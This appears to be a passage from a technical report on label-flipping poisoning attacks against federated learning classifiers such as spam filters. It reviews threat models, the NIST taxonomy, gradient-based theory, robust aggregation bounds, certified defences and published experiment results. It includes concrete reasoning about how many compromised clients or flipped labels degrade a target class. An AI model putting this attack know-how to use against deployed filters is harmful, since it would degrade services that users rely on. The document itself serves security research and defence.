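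The unevenness can matter for robust aggregation rules. In the 50-client federation, where a tenth of the clients are malicious, three or more of the five selected clients are malicious in about 0.5% of rounds. A run of 200 rounds has a 62% chance of containing at least one such round. Malicious clients then form a majority, and the median for any parameter can be a value that one of them sent.

Some experiments remove this randomness by putting a fixed number of attackers in every round. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) criticises this for greatly exaggerating the attacker's power. With one malicious client in every 50-client round, the attacker has a constant weight of 2%, which is 20 times its average weight if 0.1% of clients were malicious and selected at random.

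Random selection also limits what any one client can do. If the server draws 50 phones per round from a million, for 10,000 rounds, each phone takes part 0.5 times on average. About 61% never take part, and only 9% take part more than once. An attacker who wants to adapt during training would need clients that share what they learn, because most are selected at most once.

But selection isn't always random. Tolpegin and colleagues note that phones usually have to be charging to take part, so an attacker could keep its devices plugged in during the day, when most people are using theirs. A client might also exaggerate its capabilities to get selected, according to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*.

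Tolpegin and colleagues model this kind of influence with $\alpha$ (unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter), the probability that any given place in a round goes to a malicious client. They test values from 0.6 to 0.9 and describe 0.6 as close to the availability of honest participants. This is misleading for their default federation, where equal availability would mean $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.6, each of the five malicious clients is 13.5 times as likely to fill a place as each of the 45 honest ones, and about 99% of rounds include at least one malicious client. These experiments therefore test an attacker with considerable control over selection.

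### Eight combinations and the two that remain

All these attackers operate through clients, and the literature usually assumes that the server is honest, meaning that it selects clients and combines their updates as promised. Tolpegin and colleagues state this assumption. Avent and colleagues note that someone who controlled the server could easily carry out both targeted and untargeted attacks, but they do not study that case. The assumption is less safe when the share of malicious clients is very high. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone who could control more than a tenth of a large app's clients, such as an insider at the company, could probably control the server too.

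In this setting, Shejwalkar and colleagues try to identify the attackers that matter for deployed systems. They consider only attackers who aim for untargeted damage and have partial knowledge of the data. This leaves three choices with two values each, or eight combinations.

| Poisoning | Knowledge of the model | Timing | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No-box | Offline | Impossible, since breaking into a client reveals the model |
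| Model | No-box | Online | Impossible for the same reason |
| Model | White-box | Offline | Unreasonable, since this attacker could mount a stronger online attack |
| Model | White-box | Online | Kept |
| Data | No-box | Offline | Kept |
| Data | No-box | Online | Impractical, since the attacker cannot adapt to a model it cannot see |
| Data | White-box | Offline | Unreasonable, since this attacker could poison the model instead |
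| Data | White-box | Online | Unreasonable for the same reason |

Shejwalkar and colleagues keep two types of attacker, which differ in how many clients they can compromise as well as in what they control. The white-box online model poisoner has to break into each device it uses, so they allow it only a tenth as many clients as the no-box offline data poisoner. Plain source-to-target label flipping fits the no-box offline data poisoner, even though these threat models were developed for untargeted attacks.

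### Does a client that receives the model have no-box knowledge?

The scheme depends on the claim that a data poisoner cannot see the model, even though the server sends it to the poisoner's device. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that production apps keep two models on the phone, one that answers the user and one in training. They argue that querying the first reveals nothing about the second, so the attacker would have to break into the device to see the model in training.

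Avent and colleagues' survey, also co-authored by Peter Kairouz, says that black-box access is "generally *not* the case in federated learning", because the server broadcasts the model to participants. The two positions are compatible if "client" means the phone and "attacker" means the person pressing the spam button, since the phone has the parameters but the person may have no way to read them. Whether the attacker has only no-box knowledge then depends on the device's security. That limit is plausible for an ordinary phone, but much less so for a phone whose owner has administrator control or for a hospital that runs the training on its own machines. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* assumes that an attacker who controls a client knows the current global model, and treats this assumption as well grounded.

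Even for a locked phone, "no insight" is too strong. Suppose the provider releases a new filter from the same federation every month. A spammer can send itself test messages and see which ones get through. The results come from an older model, but the model in training probably misses similar kinds of spam. Neither "no-box" nor "white-box" describes an attacker who can see an older model's outputs.

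Such feedback also weakens the case against no-box online attacks. A spammer who finds that the latest release still blocks their messages can relabel more mail without seeing the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam classifier. They note that the attackers created the poison after the model's release and relied on the provider to keep updating the model. They do not describe the classifier as federated, but the case shows that attackers can poison a model during its lifetime without access to its parameters.

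Researchers have already designed white-box data poisoning attacks, which weakens the case against including them in threat models. Xie and colleagues describe PoisonGAN, in which the attacker uses the global model received by a client to train an image generator. Once the global model assigns the generated images to the source class, the attacker gives them false labels. The attacker doesn't need the client's own data.

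Xie and colleagues also describe a "semi-targeted" attack that uses the global model to choose the target class. It picks the class whose internal representation in the model is closest to that of the source class. When clients' data are heterogeneous, it instead tries different labels on source-class examples and picks the label that produces the smallest gradient. This helps an attacker who would accept any wrong class, but not a spammer who needs spam to be classified as "legitimate".

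An attacker who can read the model can't necessarily change the training code. A hospital employee might have permission to inspect the model and label scans but not to change the training software. Attestation could also block modified code without hiding the parameters. Shejwalkar and colleagues would argue that anyone who can read the model can also send false updates, which would be more effective than poisoning labels. That is probably true on a phone the attacker has broken into.

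An attacker could also use one compromised phone to get a copy of the model and a thousand ordinary accounts to change labels based on it. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that reading the current model in most rounds would require control of a large number of devices. That number depends on how many devices are selected per round. With a million phones and 50 selected per round, the attacker needs about 14,000 devices to have at least one selected in half the rounds. With 5,000 selected per round, it needs only about 140. If an old copy of the model is good enough, the attacker needs only one device that has been selected once.

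The two retained combinations are therefore useful reference cases for attacks on phones, but they do not cover every realistic attacker. The dispute about access makes little difference for plain label flipping. In Tolpegin and colleagues' setup, the server sends the new parameters to all participants after every round, including the malicious ones, but the attack does not use them. Access matters once an attacker uses the model to decide which labels to change.

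### How the NIST taxonomy divides the same ground

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers machine learning in general. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It lists six capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of test data, control of source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit", which is a restriction because it applies to attackers who cannot choose labels. Its three levels of knowledge do not match the terms used in federated learning.

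| In Shejwalkar and colleagues' scheme | Closest match in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|
| No-box knowledge | Black-box, without the ability to query the model |
| White-box knowledge of the model, partial knowledge of data | Gray-box |
| White-box knowledge of the model, full knowledge of data | White-box |
| Data poisoning | Control of training data |
| Model poisoning | Control of the model, or of source code if the attacker rewrites the training program |
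| Offline or online timing | No separate entry |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong. NIST's white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data. An attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data is gray-box, like a federated client that can read the global model but not the training data in other clients' mailboxes. Two papers could therefore both use the term "white-box" but make different assumptions about whether the attacker has every client's data.

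The aggregation rule also has no separate entry. Vassilev and colleagues include knowledge of defences in their broad definition of white-box attacks. By that definition, Shejwalkar and colleagues' no-box attacker has one piece of white-box knowledge, because it knows the server's aggregation rule, but it doesn't know the model and knows little else.

NIST's lists of capabilities and knowledge also omit collusion, the number of malicious clients and how often they take part. These matter mainly in federated learning, and the taxonomy mentions some of them only when discussing particular attacks. For example, it notes that most backdoors fade if compromised clients do not take part regularly. A label-flipping study that used only NIST's terms could leave out whether the attacker took part in 5% of rounds or all of them.

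Vassilev and colleagues call label flipping a simple black-box strategy for degrading a whole model, though it may need a large share of poisoned examples. For targeted poisoning, they call it effective when the attacker controls the labels, and they say this is why most research on targeted poisoning studies the harder clean-label case. In federated learning, the spam button gives the attacker control of the labels, so most of this research skips the ordinary case.

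NIST defines targeted poisoning more narrowly than this report does, as an attack on a small number of chosen inputs instead of a whole class. Its nearest category to source-to-target flipping is subpopulation poisoning, which targets every input in a group that shares certain features. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, but needs more poisoned examples as the group grows. A spammer who wants to get ads for one brand of watch past the filter therefore needs far fewer false labels than one who wants to get all spam through.

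## Theory: how much damage false labels can do

False labels affect the shared model only through the gradients that clients compute from them. A gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and a training step moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. The damage an attacker can do by changing only labels therefore depends on how much relabelling can change a gradient. Sun and colleagues derive this for a single step, as part of explaining why their BoTPA attack works.

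### One client's step

Let $p_c(x; w)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $w$ gives to class $c$ for input $x$, and let $\pi_{k,c}$ be the share of class $c$ in client $k$'s data. With true labels, the client's loss is

$$L_k(w) = -\sum_c \pi_{k,c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y=c}\big[\log p_c(x; w)\big]$$

Relabelling the source class $s$ as the target class $t$ changes one term of this sum, in which $\log p_t$ replaces $\log p_s$. Now take one step with learning rate $\eta$ from the same parameters, once with the true labels and once with the false ones, and subtract the results. The terms for all other classes cancel, which leaves

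$$\Delta_k = \eta\, \pi_{k,s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y=s}\big[\nabla_w \log p_t(x; w) - \nabla_w \log p_s(x; w)\big]$$

The shift is proportional to the client's share of source-class examples, so a mailbox without spam contributes nothing. In expectation, the shift moves the model toward giving source-class inputs a higher probability of the target class and a lower probability of the source class.

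Most classifiers compute a score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The difference $\log p_t - \log p_s$ is therefore the target score minus the source score. In softmax regression, the simplest such model, each score is a weighted sum of the input's features. The attack adds $\eta\,\pi_{k,s}\,\bar{x}_s$ to the target class's weights and subtracts the same amount from the source class's weights, where $\bar{x}_s$ is the client's average source-class example. This amount doesn't depend on the current parameters, so the push is as strong late in training as at the start.

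Suppose 40% of a mailbox is spam, the learning rate is 0.1, and the word "prize" appears 0.5 times in the average spam message. Compared with one step on true labels, one step on false labels leaves the weight from "prize" to "legitimate" $0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.02$ higher and the weight from "prize" to "spam" 0.02 lower.

The formula is exact only for one step of ordinary gradient descent. After that step the two models differ, so their next gradients would differ even with the same labels. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, clients make five passes over their data per round and use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter. The derivation is therefore a better guide to the direction of the attack in those experiments than to its size.

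### Averaging over 20 clients

Sun and colleagues use 20 clients for two of their three datasets. If two of them are malicious and all hold equally many examples, federated averaging divides the sum of the two shifts by 20:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{20}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2) = 0.1\,\Delta_k$$

The last step assumes that the malicious clients have the same data distribution. In the spam example, the weight from "prize" to "legitimate" moves by 0.002 per step instead of 0.02. With ten equally common classes, $\pi_{k,s}$ is 0.1, and the global model shifts by $0.01\eta$ times the expected difference in gradients. False labels on 1% of a central dataset would cause the same shift.

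The attack repeats this push at every step, but the honest clients push back. An idealised calculation shows where the two forces balance. Let $h$ be the share of the federation's source-class examples that malicious clients hold, and suppose the model can fit the class probabilities of the combined data exactly. The false labels multiply the source class's probability by $1-h$ and add what it lost to the target class. The model therefore prefers the target class to the source class when

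$$P(t \mid x) > (1-2h)\,P(s \mid x)$$

At $h = 0.1$ the factor is 0.8. If only the source and target classes are plausible for an input, the model's answer changes only if the clean probability of the source class was between 50% and 55.6%, so a clear case of spam still goes to the spam folder. This is one reason to expect label flipping to work better on pairs of classes the model already confuses.

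If the malicious clients hold more than half of the source-class examples, however, the factor is negative, and the model assigns even clear cases to the target class. This can happen for only some kinds of input, because the effect depends on the share of false labels among similar inputs. For example, if the malicious mailboxes hold most of the federation's Portuguese spam, the filter may learn to pass spam in Portuguese and still catch the rest.

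Blanchard and colleagues proved that a Byzantine client has no such limits. It can raise the average "prize" weight across 20 equally weighted updates by 1,000 by adding 20,000 to its own value for that weight. A label flipper in the same position can shift the average by only 0.001.

### Treating label poisoning as a bounded disturbance

Robust aggregation rules protect against the client that adds 20,000. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether that protection is worth having against an attacker who can only produce the 0.001. Their motivating example is also a spam filter, in a large organisation where hackers mark the spam they receive as "non-spam".

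In their definition of label poisoning, an arbitrary fraction of the labels on the poisoned clients is false, but those clients follow the training protocol exactly. This covers any change of labels, including flipping one source class to one target class.

The training procedure differs somewhat from federated averaging. In every iteration, every client computes a gradient from one randomly chosen example and blends it into a running average called momentum. The server then combines the momenta and updates the model. Clients don't train for several steps between communications, and they all hold the same number of examples.

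Let $f$ be the average loss of the honest clients, $f_k$ the loss of honest client $k$, and $\tilde f_k$ the loss that a poisoned client computes from its false labels. The comparison rests on two constants:

$$\|\nabla f_k(w) - \nabla f(w)\| \le \xi \quad \text{for every honest client}$$

$$\|\nabla \tilde f_k(w) - \nabla f(w)\| \le A \quad \text{for every poisoned client}$$

Both conditions must hold at all parameter values $w$. The constant $\xi$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ from their average, and $A$ limits how far a poisoned client's gradient can be from that average. A Byzantine client would violate the second condition for any finite $A$.

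For softmax regression, Peng and colleagues prove that a finite $A$ exists. The part of an example's gradient that belongs to class $c$ is its feature vector multiplied by the predicted probability of $c$, minus one if $c$ is the recorded label. That multiplier stays between −1 and 1 whatever the label says. The gradient for one example therefore can't be longer than twice its feature vector. If all features are non-negative, like the brightness of pixels, the proof gives

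$$A \le 2\sqrt{C}\; \max_k \|\bar{x}_k\|$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\bar{x}_k$ is the average feature vector on client $k$. The same expression, with the maximum over honest clients only, is an upper bound on $\xi$.

When each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, $\xi$ also has a lower bound proportional to the longest average feature vector. If feature vectors are about equally long on honest and poisoned clients, $A$ is then at most a constant times $\xi$. For ten classes and nine honest clients, the proven bounds allow $A$ to be about eight times $\xi$, and the error bounds below use the squares of $A$ and $\xi$. However, Peng and colleagues measured both quantities in this setting and found them close together. They also measured finite disturbances in two small neural networks, for which they have no proof.

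### The error bounds

A rule is $\rho$-robust if the distance between its output and the honest average is at most $\rho$ times the largest distance between an honest update and that average. No rule can achieve this when half or more of the clients are malicious. For a malicious share $\delta$ below one half, $\rho$ must be at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1.

The theorems bound the learning error, which is the squared length of the honest loss's gradient, averaged over the training iterations. It is zero at a point where honest training would stop. Leaving out terms that vanish as training gets longer, the results are:

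$$\text{robust rules (Theorem 7): } O(\rho^2 \xi^2)$$

$$\text{mean (Theorem 8): } O(\delta^2 A^2)$$

$$\text{any rule (Theorem 9): } \Omega\big(\delta^2 \min\{A^2, \xi^2\}\big)$$

The symbol $O$ marks an upper bound and $\Omega$ a lower bound, both up to a constant factor. By Theorem 9, for any algorithm that treats all clients alike, there is some federation in which the error is at least this large.

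The proof uses two federations that look identical to the server. In both, 20 users receive the same newsletter. In the first, 18 honest users call it legitimate and two attackers call it spam. In the second, 16 honest users call it legitimate, two honest users call it spam, and two attackers call it legitimate. The server receives 18 votes for legitimate and two for spam in both cases, so it must produce the same filter. But the honest users' average opinion differs between the two, so the filter is wrong in at least one of them. No amount of training data and no aggregation rule can remove this error, because the server never receives the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

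When the honest data are so heterogeneous that $A$ is at most a constant times $\xi$, the mean's upper bound and the general lower bound both become $\delta^2$ times the same quantity. The mean is then "order-optimal", meaning that no other rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Intuitively, a robust rule protects against poisoned updates but also discards or shrinks unusual honest ones, and when clients are very different, this does about as much harm as the poisoned updates would.

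The bounds for particular rules show how that disadvantage grows. FABA repeatedly drops the update farthest from the average. Centered clipping shortens each update's difference from a reference point and then averages. The table divides each rule's bound by the mean's, ignoring constants, when $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order.

| Rule | Error bound | Ratio at $\delta = 0.1$ | Ratio at $\delta = 0.3$ |
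|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 2.0 | 100 |
| Centered clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 10 | 3.3 |

These ratios compare upper bounds, and a robust rule could do much better than its bound on an actual federation. So the theorems show that the mean is hard to beat in the worst case, a weaker claim than the paper's title makes.

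The mean's bound also holds for any malicious share below 100%, but an order-optimal rule can still be inaccurate. At $\delta = 0.9$ the bound is $0.81A^2$, nearly the square of the largest disturbance the attacker can cause. The lower bound implies only that other rules can't avoid an error of that order either.

### What the bounds mean for a source-to-target attack

None of these theorems bounds the attack success rate. The learning error combines all of the model's errors on the honest clients' data, so the same value could result from small mistakes in all ten classes or from what a targeted attacker wants, which is for one class to be misclassified as another.

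The gap is widest in the setting where the mean does better in theory. Suppose one malicious client holds every example of the digit 7 and labels them all as 2. The honest clients have no 7s, so their average loss doesn't depend on how the model classifies 7s. A model could have zero learning error and still classify every 7 as a 2.

Peng and colleagues' most heterogeneous experiment has this structure, with ten clients, one of them poisoned, and one class per client. Their "static" attack changes each label $b$ to $9-b$, which on a single-class client is a source-to-target flip. The mean had the best accuracy of all the aggregation rules, though still below the accuracy without an attack. But it may also have had a very high attack success rate, because every training example of the source class carried the target label. The paper reports only accuracy, so we can't tell.

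Its experiments cover softmax regression and a small two-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Besides the static attack, they include a "dynamic" one that changes each label to the least probable class under the current global model instead of a stand-in. When every client had a random sample of all classes, most aggregation rules came close to the unattacked accuracy, and the mean was clearly the worst for softmax regression. With one class per client, the mean was best for all three models. It generally remained best for the two networks when two or three of the ten clients were poisoned.

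The most informative results are for the two-layer network, where Peng and colleagues varied both the heterogeneity of the data and the probability that the poisoned client flips each label. The table shows test accuracy in per cent under the static attack at full strength. The last row gives the unattacked result for the most heterogeneous split. A smaller Dirichlet parameter means more heterogeneous data. LFighter is a defence that Jebreel and colleagues designed against label flipping.

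| Dirichlet parameter | Mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 1 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.05 | 85.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 81.1 |
| 0.03 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |
| 0.01, no attack | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |

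When the attack is at full strength, the mean performs best only in the most heterogeneous of the six splits. In the 0.1 and 0.03 splits, it is about 11 points behind LFighter. It does better against weaker attacks. It comes first in 21 of the 36 combinations of heterogeneity and flipping probability, but six of those 21 involve no flipping.

The last row also shows that the mean wins at 0.01 because it starts from a higher accuracy, not because the attack hurts it less. Without any attack, the trimmed mean already scores 14.5 points less than the mean, because it discards honest updates. The attack then lowers the mean's accuracy by 9.5 points, at least as much as it lowers any other rule's. A ten-class model would lose about the same amount by getting one class entirely wrong, which is what a targeted attacker would hope for.

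Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when data are sufficiently heterogeneous or when the disturbance from false labels is comparable to the differences between honest clients. Their evidence supports this for overall accuracy at the extreme end of the range. Neither the theorems nor the experiments show which rule to use for protecting a particular source class.

### Can poisoned data imitate any gradient?

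Peng and colleagues treat poisoned data as a milder threat than arbitrary updates. An earlier paper, *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), seems to contradict this. It proves that in a certain class of systems, an attacker can achieve with poisoned data whatever it could achieve by sending false gradients, provided that those gradients converge.

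One direction of the equivalence is easy. Anyone with a poisoned dataset can compute its gradients and send those, as *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) notes when it restates the result. The other direction is hard because it requires finding data that have the same effect as given false gradients.

The proof concerns personalised federated learning, in which each user $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$ and all users share a global model $g$. Training minimises

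$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \|g - \theta_n\|^2$$

where $D_n$ is user $n$'s data and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the personal models and the global model pull on each other. (The theorem also allows some other forms of the second term.) The losses must be convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, and the learning rate constant. Most importantly, a user who supplies enough data consistent with some preferred model must end up with a personal model close to it, whatever the others do. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have this property.

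The attacker starts from a sequence of false gradients that would move the global model to a chosen target. The attacker then works out which fixed personal model would have the same long-run effect, makes up inputs, and labels them as that personal model would. It adds more of these examples until training on them reproduces the personal model. The global model ends up as close to the target as the attacker wants.

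For linear regression, one made-up example is enough. Its feature vector must grow in proportion to the number of users $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$, so a simple outlier check could catch it. The attacker can instead spread the effect over a number of examples proportional to $N^2$, with feature vectors of normal size. On MNIST, Farhadkhani and colleagues used 2,000 made-up images against 60,000 honest ones held by ten users. The global model took 0s for 1s, 1s for 2s and so on through all ten digits. The made-up images contained pixel values outside the valid range, but a version restricted to valid values also worked, though it needed far more images.

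A label-only attacker cannot invent inputs or add examples, and the equivalence proof needs both. Peng and colleagues' bound on $A$ is proportional to the length of the average feature vector, so an attacker who can stretch the features can make $A$ as large as it likes. The bounded-disturbance assumption then fails, and the equivalence proof relies on this same control over the features. The two results are compatible because they are about attackers with different capabilities. A spammer who also writes the messages in its own mailbox is no longer a label-only attacker and has some of the freedom that Farhadkhani and colleagues assume.

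The equivalence proof also requires a property that deep neural networks generally lack, partly because many different parameter settings compute the same function. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest applying the result to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed, but the attacker would then have to produce inputs with a prescribed internal representation. The equivalence also doesn't guarantee that a gradient attack will succeed. When Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced the squared distance in the formula above with the plain distance, which caps each user's influence on the global model, their gradient attack on MNIST failed.

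Both papers derive lower bounds that grow with heterogeneity, the differences between honest clients. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that with $F$ malicious clients out of $N$, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest clients' preferred models. With two malicious clients out of 20, that is one ninth of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues' bound grows with heterogeneity even though their attacker can change only labels.

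### Choosing new labels at every step

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker closer to the label-only case. This attacker cannot change features and can flip only a limited number of labels. However, it sees the model, the other clients' data and the honest gradient, and it chooses new flips at every epoch (pass through the data).

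Their main analysis covers logistic regression with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a server that averages. The gradient over $N$ examples is

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where $\sigma(w^\top x_i)$ is the predicted probability of class 1. A label enters only through $y_i$, so flipping it adds or subtracts $x_i/N$. With $m$ labels under its control, the attacker can produce at most $2^m$ different gradients, whereas a Byzantine attacker can choose from infinitely many.

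Among these gradients, the attacker wants the one that points farthest from a reference direction $d$. In the untargeted version, $d$ is the step that honest training would take. In the version called "targeted", $d$ points away from a model the attacker has chosen, so opposing $d$ moves training towards that model. The attacker computes $s_i = d^\top x_i$ for each example it controls, then minimizes $\sum_i s_i y_i$ by assigning label 1 where $s_i$ is negative and label 0 elsewhere.

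El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi claim that their algorithm is optimal at each epoch. This is correct if the attacker may flip all the labels it controls, but not for a smaller budget, at least as they write the algorithm. Suppose the attacker controls two examples, one with $s = -1$ and label 0 and the other with $s = 5$ and label 1, and may flip one label. Flipping the second label lowers the sum from 5 to 0. The algorithm starts with the smallest $s_i$, so it flips the first label and lowers the sum only to 4. Their results for small budgets may therefore understate what this attacker could do.

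The reported harm is still considerable. On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, flipping 0.1% of the labels at each epoch reduced accuracy by around 6%, and flipping up to 25% reduced it to the level of random guessing. With all ten classes, flipping 5% reduced accuracy by 10–19%. For a fixed total number of flips, the attack did more damage when the attacker controlled more examples and flipped a smaller fraction of them.

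The 0.1% figure understates how many examples the attacker affects over the whole training run. The attacker receives a new random subset of the data at every epoch, and the old labels return to their true values afterwards. If it controls 0.1% of the data at a time and flips every label in it, about 18% of the examples will have had a false label at some point during the 200 epochs. A spammer with a fixed set of mailboxes could not reach so many examples. The images also kept their original pixel scale, and each flip changes the gradient by a multiple of the whole feature vector, so large pixel values may have made single flips unusually powerful.

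This result doesn't conflict with that of Peng and colleagues either. An attacker with full knowledge still changes only labels, so the attack stays within their bound on $A$ as long as the features are fixed, but a disturbance within that bound can still ruin a model. The experiments also spread the data at random between attacker and honest clients, which is the setting where Peng and colleagues found the mean weakest, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi didn't test any rule other than the mean.

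| | Peng and colleagues | Farhadkhani and colleagues | El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses | Labels | Features, labels and number of examples | Labels, anew at every epoch |
| Model in the proofs | Any with a finite $A$, including softmax regression | Personalised models with convex losses | Logistic regression |
| Server combines updates by | Mean or robust rules | Adding up gradients | Mean |
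| Measure of harm | Gradient of the honest loss | Distance from a chosen model | Test accuracy |

The last row shows the main obstacle to applying these results to source-to-target flipping. Even El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's "targeted" attack aims at a list of parameters. In their experiments, those parameters belong to a model that swaps two classes or shifts all ten labels by one. An attacker could in principle choose a model that confuses just one class with another, but El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi did not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

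### Certified guarantees

Other work gives guarantees for individual predictions, which is closer to what a user of the filter cares about. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that gives a number $r$ with each prediction. Changing any $r$ or fewer of the training labels is guaranteed not to change that prediction.

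The method imagines training a classifier many times, each time after flipping every training label at random with probability $q$. The final answer is the majority vote of all these classifiers. If the majority is large, a few deliberate flips can't overturn it, because the random flips already drown them out. For two classes and a majority share $v$, the simplest version of the guarantee is

$$r \le \frac{-\log\big(4v(1-v)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big((1-q)/q\big)}$$

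With a 99% majority and $q = 0.3$, the right-hand side is 4.8, so the answer is safe against four flips. With the same majority and $q = 0.1$, it is 0.9, so the answer isn't guaranteed safe against even one flip. More noise therefore gives a larger guarantee for the same majority, but makes large majorities harder to get. A calculation that takes more compute certifies about twice as many flips.

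Training thousands of classifiers for every answer would be impractical. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using least-squares classification, in which the score is a weighted sum of the training labels. They can then bound the majority share with a formula, without repeated training. The features must be obtained without using the suspect labels, for instance from a network trained on other data.

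The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system and picks a different set of flips for each test input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and certifies against a given number of flips. On a dog-or-fish task with 1,800 training images, it was 81.3% at 23 flips. With the same number of flips, Rosenfeld and colleagues could change more than 99% of an undefended model's answers. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and fell to the level of random guessing beyond 427. A prediction without a certificate may still be safe, because the method can fail to prove it.

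Malicious clients in federated learning can easily exceed these numbers. If 20 clients share CIFAR-10 evenly, each holds 250 images of every class. One malicious client that relabels all its aeroplanes as birds creates 250 false labels, and two create 500. The guarantee at 175 flips covers neither case, and 500 flips is beyond the point where certified accuracy is better than chance.

The classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues also needs all training features and labels in one place, which federated learning is meant to avoid. Its guarantee is stated as a number of labels, but an attacker in a federation gains or loses control of whole clients. A guarantee that a prediction will withstand any two malicious clients would be easier to apply than one covering 175 false labels, because the operator knows roughly how many clients there are but not how many source-class examples each one holds.

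## Experiments with simple source-to-target flipping

Researchers use simulated federations to measure how often a poisoned model misclassifies the source class as the target class, such as aeroplanes as birds, because no theorem predicts this rate. For simple source-to-target flipping, later papers still cite the experiments that Tolpegin and colleagues ran in 2020.

### The 2020 experiments

Tolpegin and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They split each training set randomly among 50 clients, so each client held about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images or 1,200 Fashion-MNIST images, with nearly the same mix of classes. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, each client trained for one pass over its data, and the server took the unweighted mean of the results. The models were small convolutional networks that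 reached 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.75% on Fashion-MNIST when trained centrally on all the clean data.

Tolpegin and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 2% (one client) to 50% (25 clients). For each dataset, they chose one pair of classes that the unattacked model often confused, one that it rarely confused and one in between. They averaged most results over ten runs.

In a simulation, unlike in a live federation, the experimenters know which clients are malicious, hold the true labels and can rerun the training without the attack, so they can attribute a loss of recall to the false labels. But they also choose what share of the clients is malicious. Ten per cent is five clients in this experiment but would be 100,000 phones in a federation of a million, and the experiment can't show whether any attacker could control that many.

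### How much recall the source class lost

The table shows the loss of source-class recall, in percentage points, at three shares of malicious participants. The figure for coats at 10% is a rounded value from the paper's text.

| Source → target | Clean confusion rate | Loss at 10% | Loss at 30% | Loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane → bird | 1.6% | 10.2 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| Car → truck | 5.6% | 6.0 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
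| Dog → cat | 20.0% | 7.9 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
| Trouser → dress | 1.8% | 2.3 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Coat → shirt | 5.1% | about 20 | 28.7 | 58.9 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 11.8% | 7.3 | 19.9 | 43.4 |

When malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats, one such client out of 50 had no measurable effect, and two reduced recall by 3.2 points. Recall fell by 7.92 points with five malicious clients, 25.4 with ten and 49.5 with fifteen. With twenty, the model recognised no dogs. Tripling the malicious share from 10% to 30% multiplied the drop in recall by about six. This fits the idealised calculation, in which honest labels keep clear cases correctly classified until false labels nearly outnumber them.

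Trousers show the same pattern more sharply. The unattacked model rarely misclassifies them as dresses, and they lost only 2.4 points at a malicious share of 20%, but 40.3 at 30%. The small rounds probably contribute to this jump, because malicious clients form a majority in about 5% of five-client rounds when they make up 20% of the federation, and in about 15% when they make up 30%.

With a malicious share of 40%, the attack on dogs lowered global accuracy only from 78.3% to 74.4%, even though recall on dogs fell from 69.2% to zero. That loss of recall alone would have lowered global accuracy by 6.9 points, so the other nine classes must have gained about 30 points of recall in total. Cats probably account for most of the gain, since a model that never predicts "dog" can't misclassify a cat as one.

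The survey by Xie and colleagues repeats the most alarming result, that a malicious share of only 4% cut recall by 10 points on Fashion-MNIST. This is again a rounded figure from the original paper's text, and it applies to coats. The table in that paper gives drops at 4% of 7.2 points for coats, 2.2 for shirts and 0.4 for trousers.

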